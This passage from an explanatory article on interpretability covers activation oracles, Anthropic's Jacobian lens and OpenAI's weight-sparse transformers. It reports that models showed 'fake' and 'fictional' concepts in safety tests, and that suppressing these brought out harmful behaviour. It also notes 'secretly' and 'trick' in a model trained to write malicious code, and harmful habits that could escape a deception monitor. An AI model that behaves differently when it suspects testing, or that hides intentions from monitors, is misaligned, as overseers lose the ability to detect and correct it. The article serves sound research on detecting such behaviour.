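| Identify a hidden instruction that the target follows | 59% | 52% |

The oracle had not been trained on activations from models trained in this way, and it needed only one question where earlier methods used up to four steps. Still, it got the secret word wrong in almost four out of five cases. On a task that involved identifying which harmful subject a model had been trained on, the oracle only matched an earlier method.

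Activation oracles don't learn to express uncertainty, so they often give wrong answers when they have little information, and an analyst has to check each answer by other means. The oracles also don't explain how the target model computed anything, so their answers can't replace an attribution graph. They may be unnecessary for some common tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect when a model was making up facts, but that prompting a model also worked well.

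#### Does the oracle read thoughts or just the text?

An oracle can produce a correct answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations, a problem called text inversion. For example, it might recover "dull and far too long" from the activations on a film review and use that phrase to classify the review as negative, which an analyst could have done by reading the review.

Researchers trained target models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name, so the prompt did not contain the facts being tested. An oracle then had to use the model's activations to answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of questions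 correctly, so their oracles missed most of what the models could report. Some of those facts may not be present in the activations until someone asks about them.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate and that the original training data had faults. Its proposed improvements include a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and tokens at once, and text that the target model wrote itself. According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels, which nobody has found yet.

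### A dictionary made from the vocabulary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, the lens assigns one direction to every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary therefore fixes the number of entries, however much the model knows, and each entry already has its token as a label.

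To build the lens, a program measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the model's final activations, on the same token and on later ones. It averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here *h* is the activation a researcher wants to read, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. *norm* is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context.

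The lens needs no labelled examples and only one matrix per layer. Building it for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about four hours on an H100, while the SAE in the earlier table takes 66 hours for one layer. The four-hour figure is a calculation that assumes 100-token prompts and one backward pass for each of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions.

The words at the top of the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, they included "halfway" and "done". In some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those concepts sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up "secretly" and "trick". These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the lens would miss a harmful intention.

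The lens's readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The basic version can't represent a concept that takes more than one token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions that can. They also found that most of the model's features lie outside the space that the lens covers. When they stopped Claude from using this space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. Anthropic lists simple recall and correct grammar among the abilities that don't depend on this space.

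If a model has to use this small space to plan a deception, researchers could monitor the space for such plans without interpreting everything else. But a harmful habit that needs no deliberation might work entirely outside the space, and the lens would miss it.

### Moving the cost into training

Another way to avoid a large dictionary is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most connections between units to be zero. Each unit then interacts with only a few others, so researchers have far fewer links to follow.

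Gao compares the resulting circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. The sparse models need only about six channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, which works out to about 250 times fewer parts. The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text, not just over examples of the task.

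People still have to read these circuits, and Gao says that a day's work is often enough to understand one fully. That is longer than the few hours Anthropic reports for an attribution graph, but the result covers a whole behaviour and leaves much less unexplained. Neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, so the model as a whole is less clear. Gao also says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

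The main cost is training and running the model. In a hypothetical case where one weight in 100 is nonzero, a sparse model needs 100 times as many weights as an ordinary model to have the same number of working connections. Each token then takes about 100 times as much computing, unless the program can skip the zeros. At a fixed budget, the sparse model therefore has to be far smaller and less capable. Gao suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next goal.

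Google DeepMind sees no sign that methods like weight-sparse training will become cheap enough, and Gao accepts that it can't scale to the most capable models. He hopes instead that small models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, making the larger models easier to interpret. A sparse model might also help to explain an existing model on one narrow subject, if researchers can train the two to represent that subject in the same way. This too would be a partial method, and researchers would have to choose the subject in advance.
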